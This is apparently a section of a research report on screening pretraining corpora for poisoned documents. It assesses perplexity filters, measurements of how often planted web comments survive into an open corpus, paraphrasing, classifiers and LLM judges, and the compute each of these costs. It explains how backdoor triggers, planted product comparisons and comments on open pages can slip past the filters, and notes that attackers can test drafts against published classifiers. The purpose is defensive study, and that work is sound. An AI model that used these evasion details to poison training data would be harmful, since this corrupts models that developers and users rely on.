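If fluent poison has low perplexity, a filter could flag low-perplexity text as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this might help, and on two of their datasets it would. Flagging low perplexity instead of high gives an AUROC of 0.90 for the tweets and 0.92 for the sensitive requests. On average, 8% to 10% of the clean inputs in those datasets scored below a poisoned one, so a filter that started with the lowest perplexity would have to discard about that much clean text to reach it. For MMLU the figure is 41%.

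They also ranked examples by how well a model predicted the expected answer after two rounds of fine-tuning on the poisoned data. On the tweets and the sensitive requests, every poisoned answer was easier to predict than every clean one, so a filter that removed the most predictable answers instead of the least predictable would have separated them perfectly. But those poisoned answers were all alike, a single label or a direct refusal, and the model had already learned them. In pretraining, a model is trained on most documents only once or a few times, and a poisoned web page is far longer than a label.

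*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) considers flagging documents with low perplexity, instead of high, in text collections that a question-answering system searches. In a collection of financial texts, the adversarial documents were more fluent than the clean ones, and the paper concludes that flagging low perplexity would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. In a collection of general-knowledge passages, the adversarial documents clustered around a perplexity of 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1, while the clean passages averaged 29.0, with a standard deviation of 101.1. Because the clean passages' standard deviation is so much larger than their average, a few of them must have scored in the hundreds and most well below 29, many probably near the adversarial documents.

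A web corpus contains a great deal of legitimate text with low perplexity. Licence agreements, cookie notices, and templated product pages are easy to predict because the scoring model was trained on many like them, and a page that repeats itself becomes easy to predict after the first repetition. Deduplication removes exact copies but can leave templates filled in with different names and prices. Machine-written text unrelated to any attack scores low for the same reason as machine-written poison.

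Flagging documents for unusually low perplexity would therefore be almost useless for detecting poison. Suppose a low threshold flagged 90% of 250 fluent poisoned documents and 1% of 260 million clean ones. It would flag 225 poisoned documents among 2.6 million clean ones, or about one in 11,600. Deleting the flagged pages would shrink the corpus by only about 1%, but it would remove some of the clean, well-edited prose that older perplexity filters aimed to keep.

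### Legitimate text with a high score

Filtering out high-perplexity text also discards a lot of unusual text that has nothing wrong with it. In the clean columns of the BenchDoor table, the median exam question scored 25 and the median tweet 233 under the same GPT-2 model, so any threshold below 233 would discard more than half of the clean tweets.

Badly scanned books and newspapers score higher still. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* used CCNet's models to find scans with too many recognition errors, and the threshold had to be chosen by hand for each collection. It discarded documents with perplexity above 2,310 in American Stories, a collection of old newspapers, and above 1,500 in Eurovoc, a collection of European Union documents. Using the Eurovoc threshold for the newspapers would have removed every page between 1,500 and 2,310, which the paper judged good enough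 to keep.

Perplexity filters can wrongly remove text in minority languages and dialects because the scoring model's training data contains so little of it. The filtered web corpus that Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed has 113 megabytes of Swiss German and 634 gigabytes of German, about 5,600 times as much. A model trained on such a mixture will assign Swiss German high perplexity. A rule that discards the 0.1% of the combined text with the highest perplexity could delete all of the Swiss German, which would make up less than a fifth of the discarded text (own calculation). *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar concern that filters using trained classifiers may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language.

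Encoded strings are the hardest to tell from gibberish. Web pages sometimes contain images or keys written as text in base64, which uses 64 characters. If the characters are effectively random and each token covers two of them, every token is one of 4,096 equally likely possibilities, so the string's perplexity is at least 4,096. Perplexity alone cannot separate a page that is mostly such a string from a page of random tokens.

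Logs and tables can have high or low perplexity. Suppose a table of measurements alternates between unpredictable three-digit numbers, each with a perplexity of 1,000, and nearly certain separators, each with a perplexity of 1.2. The geometric mean is about 35, close to that of normal prose, although half the tokens are unpredictable. Window scoring would not flag the table either, unless the windows were very short, but removing one token at a time might flag most of the numbers. Computer code similarly mixes predictable syntax with invented names. A famous poem may score very low because the scoring model was trained on many copies of it, while an unknown poem in an odd metre may score high.

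### Which pipelines still use perplexity

Some recent projects still filter this way. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, describes a pipeline that removes documents with high perplexity under an n-gram model built with KenLM. Filtering for the Lucie dataset used the same method on scanned documents. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a faster substitute and tests it by training models on web text and GitHub code filtered with it.

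The large English web pipelines have mostly stopped using perplexity filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline and note that published pipelines omit such a filter. The rare-word trigger that caused a 3.4-point loss for film reviews therefore caused none in these three pipelines. Olmo 3's documented steps do not include a perplexity filter either. *From Data to Device* (2026), which builds a German-first model from 107 web crawl archives, relies on rules and word lists, and notes that FineWeb, RedPajama-V2 and Dolma use similar rules.

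This leaves a gap in detecting the easy cases, though other filters may cover part of it. In *Winter Soldier*, a ready-made quality classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a page of machine-made nonsense in the released FineWeb corpus, including a sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas. It came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in endless generated pages. A neural perplexity filter might well have discarded the page. A 5-gram model is less likely to, because it can check only short word sequences, and Nepenthes builds its text from word sequences in real prose.

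## Planted comments run through the filters of an open corpus

Even without a perplexity filter, a web pipeline discards most of the pages it receives, along with some of the poison. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues measured how much poison is lost this way with HalfLife, their method for estimating how much text that outsiders add to other people's pages ends up in training data. They mainly studied comments, like the ones under the article on apple trees.

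The researchers added test comments to pages archived by Common Crawl, without posting anything on live websites, and ran the result through the published pipeline for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. To check that a real comment would reach the pipeline, they also set up a private WordPress blog, commented on it and found the comment intact in the extracted text.

### Three probabilities

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

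```
P(included) = P(outsiders can post on the page)
              × P(the comment survives text extraction)
              × P(the page survives curation)

            = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055  ≈  0.0013
```

About 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl could therefore carry a planted comment into the training data, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The last factor combines three filters. The table shows how many of a million crawled pages remain at each stage, calculated from the percentages.

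| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can post on the page | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The result is an upper bound, because it assumes that someone comments on every open page and that every comment is still there when the crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues could see only the HTML of each page, so they may have counted sites whose servers block spam. They also tested only one pipeline, and others would give different figures. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes score thresholds for general English and science pages, compound rules for code, and no quality classifier for mathematics.

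The 0.13% for planted comments is a share of all crawled pages, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.067% of documents in the Dolma 3 pool that come from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. About 15% of Olmo 3's crawled documents passed the heuristic and language filters, and the quality filter kept 60% of the ones it scored, so roughly 92,000 of every million pages would survive, ignoring deduplication. The 1,300 pages with planted comments would be about 1.5% of those (own calculation). However, a comment is usually only a sentence or two of a page, so it supplies much less text than a whole Wikipedia article.

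### What the filters measure

The heuristic filters check whether a page contains usable prose. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) lists the usual features: sentence length, punctuation, repetition, and the presence of stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). In Olmo 3's run, the limits on symbols removed 22% of all crawled documents, and the limits on internal repetition removed another 12.5%. A normal comment under a normal article hardly changes any of these measurements.

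An English comment can only raise a page's score on the language filter. The share of pages that language filters remove varies widely. *OBELICS* (2023) reports 64% for a dataset of web pages with images, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports about half. The filter rejected 60% of the pages that reached it in HalfLife, but only about 12% in Olmo 3's own run (own calculation). Pages with open comment forms may be in English less often than other pages, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

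The quality filter measures how closely a page resembles chosen examples, although its name makes it sound the most like a defence. Olmo 3 uses a fastText classifier, a small, fast model that relies mainly on which words and short word sequences occur in a text. The team trained it to distinguish good examples from bad ones. The good examples were instruction data, chat conversations with AI assistants, and answers from ELI5, a forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of partly filtered web text. A page scores well if its vocabulary is closer to that of the good examples, and a false statement uses much the same vocabulary as a true one. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier corpus from the same institute, acknowledges that "quality filter" is not a proper description of these filters.

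One of the test comments claimed there is no gravity in Australia. The page with this comment scored 0.003, about 300 times the 0.00001 cutoff for the topic "education and jobs". The cutoff can be this low because the filter compares pages only with others on the same topic.

Toxicity filters come closest to judging what a text says. *Dolma*'s developers trained classifiers for hate speech and sexual content on a public set of toxic comments. The scoring service used in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* scores text for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. A polite comment recommending one company over another contains none of these.

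None of the filters uses information about who wrote a passage or why. Curators built them to improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks, and a planted claim in good English doesn't noticeably reduce that performance.

### Most removals reflect the host page

Graf and colleagues also followed comments that ordinary visitors had left on the pages, and 7.2% of these survived curation, compared with 5.5% of the planted ones. As a detector of planted comments, the pipeline has a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%, barely better than discarding pages at random. Nearly all the planted comments that disappeared were lost because the page around them was too short, not in English, or badly written. The planted text itself accounts for the loss of about a quarter of the pages that would otherwise have survived (own calculation).

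In another experiment, they had a language model rewrite test comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier ones had survived, but the survival rate did not significantly improve. This is consistent with survival depending mainly on the host page rather than the comment's wording.

Deduplication had no effect in the HalfLife test because the planted comments were short additions to pages that otherwise differed from one another. In a full corpus, it could even help an attacker. Olmo 3's deduplication keeps the newest of several near-copies, so if someone commented on a page between two crawls, the version with the comment stays.

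Advertisements were the exception, although they look like an easier way to plant text than comments because anyone can buy space on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, and none contained a text advertisement. About 93% were empty placeholders that a browser fills by running a script, and Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts. When they loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots held an advertisement, but three-quarters of them were separate embedded pages whose text never becomes part of the host page. About 6% contained text, and all of it that they inspected was automatic topic suggestions or stray code. The second probability in the formula is therefore close to zero for advertisements. This protection is a side effect of how advertising networks work, and a crawler that saved embedded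 pages could remove it.

### Rewriting as an accidental filter

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted each of the four kinds of attack used by Zhang and colleagues in 257 to 310 documents that had already passed the quality filter. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased the documents one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

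| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | the repeated passage | 1.0% |
| Unsafe answers after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes strings that serve no purpose in a sentence because the model doing the rewriting is asked for good English. If 1.2% of gibberish documents survive this step, an attacker would have to plant more than 8,000 for 100 to remain, by the arithmetic used for the 250-document threshold. Rewriting does far less to remove planted claims, because a faithful paraphrase preserves what a passage says. The content of the unsafe answers survived in 70% of documents, although the trigger rarely did, so a model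 trained on them could still learn the unsafe behaviour, but probably not the link to the trigger that makes it a backdoor.

Rewriting works as a defence only if the developer discards the originals. The corpus would then lose verse, dialect, exact quotations and other text whose value lies in its wording. A paraphraser may also mangle unusual but legitimate strings, such as part numbers and commands.

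### What the surviving text does to a model

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing planted comparisons between two companies or products, and measured how often each model preferred the one the comparisons favoured. Models trained on clean data did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over three pairs, before and after fine-tuning the models to follow instructions. The poison rates are shares of tokens.

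| Parameters | Before, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.1% poison | After, 0.001% poison | After, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Lowering the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.001% is equivalent to applying a filter with 99% recall. Such a filter would remove about five-sixths of the pre-fine-tuning effect for the smallest model, but only 41% for the largest (own calculation). Over this range of sizes, a larger model needs a better filter. The experiment did not test rates low enough to show where the effect on the 1.3B model would disappear.

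Fine-tuning reduced the shift more than filtering would have. At the 0.1% poison rate, it cut the 1.3B model's shift from 19.0 points to 2.6, and the remaining shift was about the same at every poison rate. A shift of two or three points may be mostly noise, since the clean models differed from one another by several points. These comparisons were written as a labelled exchange between a user and an assistant, which Graf and colleagues describe as easy to filter. When they removed the labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the 1.3B model's shift was 18.2 points before fine-tuning and −0.3 after.

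Relying on fine-tuning to remove the effects of poisoning would be risky. The models are tiny by current standards, and a general preference may be easier to train away than a backdoor, which ordinary fine-tuning never activates. The gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted survived post-training. Some developers also release their models before fine-tuning, when the planted preference is still fully present.

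The tested rates are also high compared with what comments could reach. If every open page carried one planted 50-token comment, planted text would make up about 0.05% of the corpus, given the 1.5% estimated above and documents of 1,400 tokens (own calculation). An attacker who reached one open page in a hundred would get to 0.0005%, half the lowest rate in the experiment, so a broad shift in preferences would be hard to cause this way. A backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents is more feasible. Extraction and curation together let through about 4% of the comments planted on open pages, so an attacker would have to post about 25 comments for each one that reaches the corpus, which is a modest obstacle for an automated campaign.

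### Treating comments separately

Graf and colleagues propose three repairs to the pipeline. The first is to have the extraction step recognise comments, so that the developer can delete them or filter them separately. Some extractors already offer part of this. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the documentation of the extractor that Olmo 3 uses, describes an option to treat comment sections as main content. Trafilatura's *Core functions*, which documents another common extractor, shows a similar option that is on by default. But toolkits built on these extractors may not expose the option. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse* documents settings for main content and image descriptions but none for comments.

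Switching on an extractor's option to remove comments does not ensure that it will recognise them. Weights & Biases' *246*, a side-by-side comparison of extractors, found that Resiliparse failed to remove clutter inside a page's main content, and that Trafilatura's strictest mode removed clutter well but was sometimes too aggressive. The task is easier because a few platforms dominate. In a sample of 100 files from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive, 84,429 pages let people comment without an account, and 66,541 of those used WordPress, so rules for WordPress alone would cover nearly four-fifths of the open pages.

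Deleting all comments would remove corrections under recipes, reports from people who tried a repair, and much of the web's informal writing. Forums and question-and-answer sites would lose the most, because outsiders write almost everything on them. The ELI5 answers that Olmo 3's developers chose as examples of good text come from such a site.

Scoring comments separately would avoid much of this loss and keep a few planted sentences from being averaged out over a long page. The filters would need new thresholds, because rules that require five sentences and classifiers trained on whole pages would also reject most legitimate comments.

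### Weighting pages by who can write on them

The second proposal is to flag pages with open comment forms or give them less weight in training. In the corpus of 260 million documents used earlier, 3.4% is about 8.8 million. If 250 poisoned documents all arrived through open forms, they would make up one in 35,000 of those pages, compared with one in a million across the whole corpus (own calculation). Flagging alone would still produce far too many false alarms, but it would be useful as the first of several stages.

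Dropping 3.4% of pages would also remove little text overall, but most of the loss would come from personal blogs and small independent sites. The article on apple trees would be dropped for having a comment form, even if nobody had ever left a comment. Large publishers with staff to manage accounts would keep their pages. Graf and colleagues warn that poison may be easier to concentrate in languages with little text on the web, but those are also the languages where losing a blog matters most to a developer.

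### Comparing snapshots of a page

The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. The comparison shows exactly which passage is new and roughly when it appeared, whereas a hash check would show only that the page had changed. Because the additions are a small fraction of the text, a developer could run slower checks on them, or look for the same claim appearing on many unrelated sites between the same two crawls.

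Crawlers revisit many pages, and *OBELICS* notes that the same addresses often recur across Common Crawl's archives. But many pipelines discard the evidence of how a page changed between visits. Olmo 3 loses it in deduplication, and the pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* removes addresses that appear in more than one archive. These pipelines would have to compare versions of a page before deduplication, on far more text. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, deduplicated only within each snapshot, so their corpus can retain versions of a page from different months for later comparison.

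Nearly everything such a comparison flags would be innocent, since visitors to active pages often add comments. Deleting all recent additions would tilt the corpus towards older discussion and remove people's first responses to new products, laws and discoveries. A developer could instead hold new comments back until they had stayed up for several crawls, giving site owners time to delete spam. The corpus would lose only a few months of discussion, but the delay would not remove planted comments from the many blogs whose owners no longer read the comments.

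## Classifiers and language-model judges that read every document

The filters in ordinary pipelines measure a page's language, layout and vocabulary, but not the purpose of its passages. Assessing purpose in every document requires a program that reads the text, which can be a small classifier trained on labelled examples or a language-model judge that follows written instructions.

Developers already run such programs over whole corpora to remove text on harmful subjects. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes automated filters for sexual content and personal data, and says that future filtering will detect individual harms separately. These are the closest existing systems to a filter for poisoned documents, and several teams have published how their filters work, what they remove and how filtering affects the trained model.

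### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train a model that knows little about the biology relevant to biological weapons. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, and screened the text in two stages.

The first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, extract terms that are unlikely to appear in general writing from expert-selected scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers and the rest in papers on general biology. The 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained two or more of the terms went to the second stage.

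The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a model with 395 million parameters that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It read long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They were this strict to avoid missing anything. On the last 50 billion tokens of training text, which contain more science than the rest, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced that to 5%, and raising its threshold to 0.5 reduced it to 2%. In the main pretraining text, the higher threshold removed 0.94% of documents. If the classifier was roughly right at that setting, about one in nine of the documents the keyword list flagged there was really about the unwanted subjects (own calculation).

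Filtering reduced the model's knowledge of the unwanted subjects. The unfiltered model answered 39.7% of questions on them correctly, averaged over two formats, where guessing gives 25%. Removing everything the keyword list flagged cut this to 29.9%, and using both stages throughout cut it to 30.5%. Scores on general benchmarks averaged 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the keyword list and 57.4% with both stages. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subjects, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

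### Where the labels come from

O'Brien's team could train a classifier because experts had already collected the papers. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write some. The models wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary biology and chemistry exam questions, and the harmful ones by answering questions from a test of knowledge about chemical, biological and other weapons.

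They then compared six ways of scoring documents. The one that took the least compute searched for names from a list, and the next was a fastText classifier. A third used two versions of a language model, one specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialised version predicted much better than the other did. In two more, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each document against a written definition of harm. The sixth was a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

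Chen's team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The best judge scored 0.96 and the small classifier 0.94. Running the judge over the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so they used the small classifier and removed documents it scored above 0.939. Accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on the tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

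Chen and colleagues also tried filtering with the small classifier followed by the judge. Although the judge had scored highest on the labelled documents, the model trained on this two-stage selection did slightly better on the weapons questions than it would have without filtering. The team suggests that real pages differ from the synthetic ones used for testing, and that a short written definition may not capture what counts as harmful.

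In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label training data for HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters that detects five kinds of harm, including hate, sexual content and misinformation. They wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o and checked its labels against those of two experts on 491 web pages, where it had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. GPT-4o then labelled 3 million pages, and the team trained HarmFormer on about 253,000 of them. HarmFormer reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81, but these figures measure its agreement with GPT-4o, whose own labels contain errors.

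The F1 score varied widely by subject. It was 0.91 for sexual content, 0.61 for ideological harm, which includes misinformation, and 0.51 for hate and violence. The prompt also transferred poorly between models. Gemma 2 27B found 23% of the harmful pages with it, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Developers therefore have to test each new pairing of prompt and judge on labelled pages. Mendu and colleagues did not train a model on filtered data, so the effect of removing what HarmFormer flags is unknown. By GPT-4o's labels, harmful pages made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb.

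### Marking tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if a planted comment takes up only a few lines of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead marked individual tokens. The model did not learn from the marked tokens during training, and a stricter version of the method replaced them with a placeholder.

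One study of pretraining data filtering used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting an unfiltered model's training compute about 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold. One possible reason for the gap is that models learn from short passages inside unrelated documents. For example, GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered French phrases in English pages.

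The method would suit comments well, because if the classifier recognised a planted passage under the apple-tree article, the developer could drop the passage and keep the article. However, the classifier must first learn what to recognise. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using the internal features of a 9-billion-parameter model that responded to medical text, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. With 224 million parameters, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.81 for the larger ModernBERT-Large. They credit pretraining on text close to the task, including medical papers, but no comparable body of text exists for poison.

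Some later work trains against flagged text as well as removing it. *DETER* (2026) applies a signal during pretraining that pushes the model away from medical knowledge. Classifier errors then affect both the text the model learns from and the text it learns to avoid. A poison screen with many false positives, used this way, would train the model to be worse at legitimate subjects.

### What one pass over the corpus costs

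A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. Training needs about six, because the model also has to compute how to change its parameters. With *S* parameters in the scorer and *M* in the model under training:

```
scoring      ≈ 2 × S × tokens scored
training     ≈ 6 × M × tokens kept

scoring as a share of training  ≈  S / (3 × M)  ×  (tokens scored / tokens kept)
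```

A scorer with 1 billion parameters that reads only the text the developer keeps uses 0.33% of the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters. A scorer with 8 billion uses 2.7%. These figures, and the others in this part, are our own calculations unless we cite a source.

The last factor depends on where in the pipeline the scorer runs. Olmo 3's pipeline had 9.7 billion documents left after low-compute rules and deduplication, and it kept 3.15 billion of them, a ratio of about three. It started with 252.6 billion, 80 times what it kept. Scoring all the starting documents with the 8-billion-parameter model would take more than twice the compute of training, even if the discarded pages were no longer than the others. A compute-heavy scorer therefore belongs near the end of the pipeline.

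The table assumes a ratio of three and pages of 1,400 tokens.

| What the scorer does | 1B scorer | 8B scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every page in full | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Reads the first 500 tokens of every page | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Reads only the 10% of pages that a nearly free first stage passes on | 0.10% | 0.80% |
| Reads every page and writes 500 tokens of reasoning about it | 1.4% | 11% |
| The same, if writing a token costs five times as much as reading one | 2.8% | 22% |

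A first stage saves the most compute, which can go toward a better second stage. It also limits recall, because the second stage never scores documents that the first stage passes as clean. If each stage catches 90% of the poison that reaches it, together they catch 81%, and 190 of 1,000 planted documents survive. That is nearly twice the 100 poisoned documents that failed to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

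The saving can also be smaller than the share of documents suggests. Only 8.4% of documents reached O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, but the operations they report for running it on the pretraining text correspond to about 88 billion tokens, or 17% of the corpus. Long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, and padding short texts to a common length may have added some unnecessary computation.

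The beginning of a page is enough to identify its subject because a page about virology usually starts with virology. Letting HarmFormer's underlying model read 1,024 tokens instead of 512 raised its F1 score by only two points. But a planted passage could be anywhere on the page, including in the comments after the article. If a planted sentence were equally likely to appear at any point in a 1,400-token page, a scorer that read only the first 500 tokens would miss it 64% of the time.

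Written reasoning takes more chip time than the operation count implies. A chip can process a page's tokens all at once, but it has to write its answer one token after another, which leaves much of its capacity idle. The table assumes a factor of five for this effect. The extra time may be worthwhile on a small share of pages. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested a judge with 14 billion parameters on answers that computers exchange while jointly training a model. On one kind of attack, the judge missed almost 86% of the poisoned answers when it gave only a verdict, and 3.75% when it reasoned first. But that judge could check whether an answer solved a given task, and few web pages come with a task.

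All these percentages are minimums. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their two-stage filter took 0.83% as many operations as training, with more than two-thirds of that spent on having Llama models label and generate examples. Yet their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 they estimate for training. Much of the difference is probably time spent loading text, matching keywords and preparing documents while the GPUs sat idle. A developer who plans from operation counts alone could underestimate the GPU time many times over, especially for a small scorer.

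Whether it is practical to run a scorer over a whole corpus depends on the size of the model being trained. Rathi and Radford call doing this with their 9-billion-parameter labelling model prohibitively expensive. For the largest model they trained, a full pass would have taken about 1.7 times as much compute as training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it would take 3% as much, not counting discarded text. Large developers can therefore run a fairly capable model over every document, and their main difficulty is specifying what it should detect.

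### Why a topic filter does not become a poison filter

The subject filters all started from examples or a definition. O'Brien's team had 24,453 papers on the unwanted subjects, and Chen's team could generate harmful answers because a test of harmful knowledge already existed. Known examples of poison are mostly texts that researchers made for their own experiments, along with the output of a few public tools such as Poison Fountain. A classifier trained on them would learn their shared features, such as a clean opening followed by random tokens, and would catch later attacks that had the same features.

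O'Brien's team faced a milder form of this problem. Their expert-selected papers were nearly all scientific articles, and a classifier trained only on those might miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news story. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 labelled web pages. They could guess which forms to cover because they knew what the knowledge was, but a developer who does not know the payload cannot do this.

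Nobody can explain how a virus replicates without using some of the field's vocabulary, which is why two words from a list of 6,178 caught 98% of the test papers on the unwanted subjects. Poisoned documents share no such vocabulary, because a backdoor can pair almost any trigger with almost any payload. An attacker can also run a published classifier on a draft to check whether it would be caught, whereas the virologists were not trying to avoid a filter.

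Missed documents can also do more harm in poisoning than in knowledge filtering. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still scored about five points above guessing, which counted as a success because the aim was to weaken their knowledge. A backdoor, however, can be fully implanted once a fixed number of poisoned documents gets through. A screen with HarmFormer's 81% recall would miss 190 of 1,000 planted documents, and one with the keyword list's 98% recall would miss 20.

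Developers also need a way to find out whether a screen has failed. Chen and colleagues learned that their two-stage filter did worse than its first stage alone only because they trained models and asked them weapons questions. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger wouldn't know what to ask. A team could plant a harmless backdoor and check whether the screen removed it, but that would measure recall only on an attack it had designed itself.

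One reason for optimism is that filtering seems to suit things a model can learn from only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works well for precise knowledge but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. They tested models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), whose training text had been filtered for harmful content in general, and these did not consistently resist later fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A backdoor resembles precise knowledge because the model can learn the link between trigger and payload only from the poisoned documents. If a screen caught nearly all of them, the backdoor should not form. A broad preference for one company is closer to a tendency, and a model may also absorb it from ordinary pages.

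Poisoned documents are also far rarer than harmful pages. At FineWeb's rate of 3.9%, harmful pages are about 40,000 times as common as 250 poisoned documents among 260 million (own calculation). A classifier with HarmFormer's accuracy can therefore be right about most pages it flags as harmful and still be wrong about almost every document it flags as poisoned.

### Screens tried on planted poison

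*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on crowdsourced training examples, some of which were written to make a model leak private data. The filters included several anomaly detectors, which flag examples unlike the rest, and a language-model judge that rated each example for qualities such as safety, confidentiality and whether it did the task. The anomaly detectors had an advantage because they were set to flag 2% of the examples, exactly the share that was poisoned. Most configurations still caught none of the poisoned examples. The best, an anomaly detector applied to the answers, had an F1 score of 0.378. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary, on-topic questions and answers.

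How much a judge knows in advance may matter as much as how capable it is. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested GPT-5.1-mini as a judge of poisoned fine-tuning data in two versions of the task. In the basic version, the judge read 1,000 samples, named any suspicious themes and removed the samples that matched them. In the other, it received a full description of the attack, including the target, the method and some examples. Like the basic judge, a developer screening a web corpus has no such description, and has far more text to search. According to the paper's subtitle, poisoning can survive defences of this kind.

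Judges also struggle to spot plain errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria that human annotators had used to find false claims, misused programming commands and broken logic in Poison Fountain's output. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92, while the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Format-based filters did no better on the tool's code. A public pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real source code, although people found defects in about two-thirds of the samples they checked from the tool.

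An error-finding judge would be of limited use as a poison detector even if it matched the humans, because mistakes are common in honest writing. If it flagged every page with a mistake, it would flag a large part of the web. The judge in *Hail to the Thief* found mistakes in the reference solutions of GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems.

### Legitimate technical text

The mistakes of subject filters show which pages a poison screen would risk removing. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short, a report on oil prices, a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET code from copying. Most of the removed documents they examined from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, seemed to be false positives. O'Brien and colleagues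 suggest that the translation exercises were removed because the classifier had been trained only on English text.

Most of the documents removed from the last phase of training were scientific papers and web pages. The model trained on data filtered by the keyword list alone lost 1.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects.

A poison screen would be most likely to wrongly flag pages that discuss attacks. Security advisories quote malicious text, papers on backdoors print their triggers, and bug reports contain long runs of meaningless characters. Similarly, most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. Mendu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by labelling pages as safe, toxic or "topical", meaning they discuss a harm neutrally. In FineWeb, topical pages outnumbered toxic ones by almost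 three to one. Pages about data poisoning probably outnumber the documents in any one attack by a much larger ratio.

Removing such pages also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out AI research that describes how a model could deceive or sabotage its developers, so that models do not learn from it. Applying the same policy to papers on data poisoning would make a model less able to help people defend against poisoning. Token-level filtering could reduce this loss by removing a quoted attack and keeping the surrounding discussion, but only if the classifier could tell where the quotation ended.

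### Text written for models

Some pages contain text that seems to address a language model rather than a human reader. Simple rules can find much of this text with very little compute. However, they would miss poison written as normal prose, and every feature they look for also occurs on legitimate pages.

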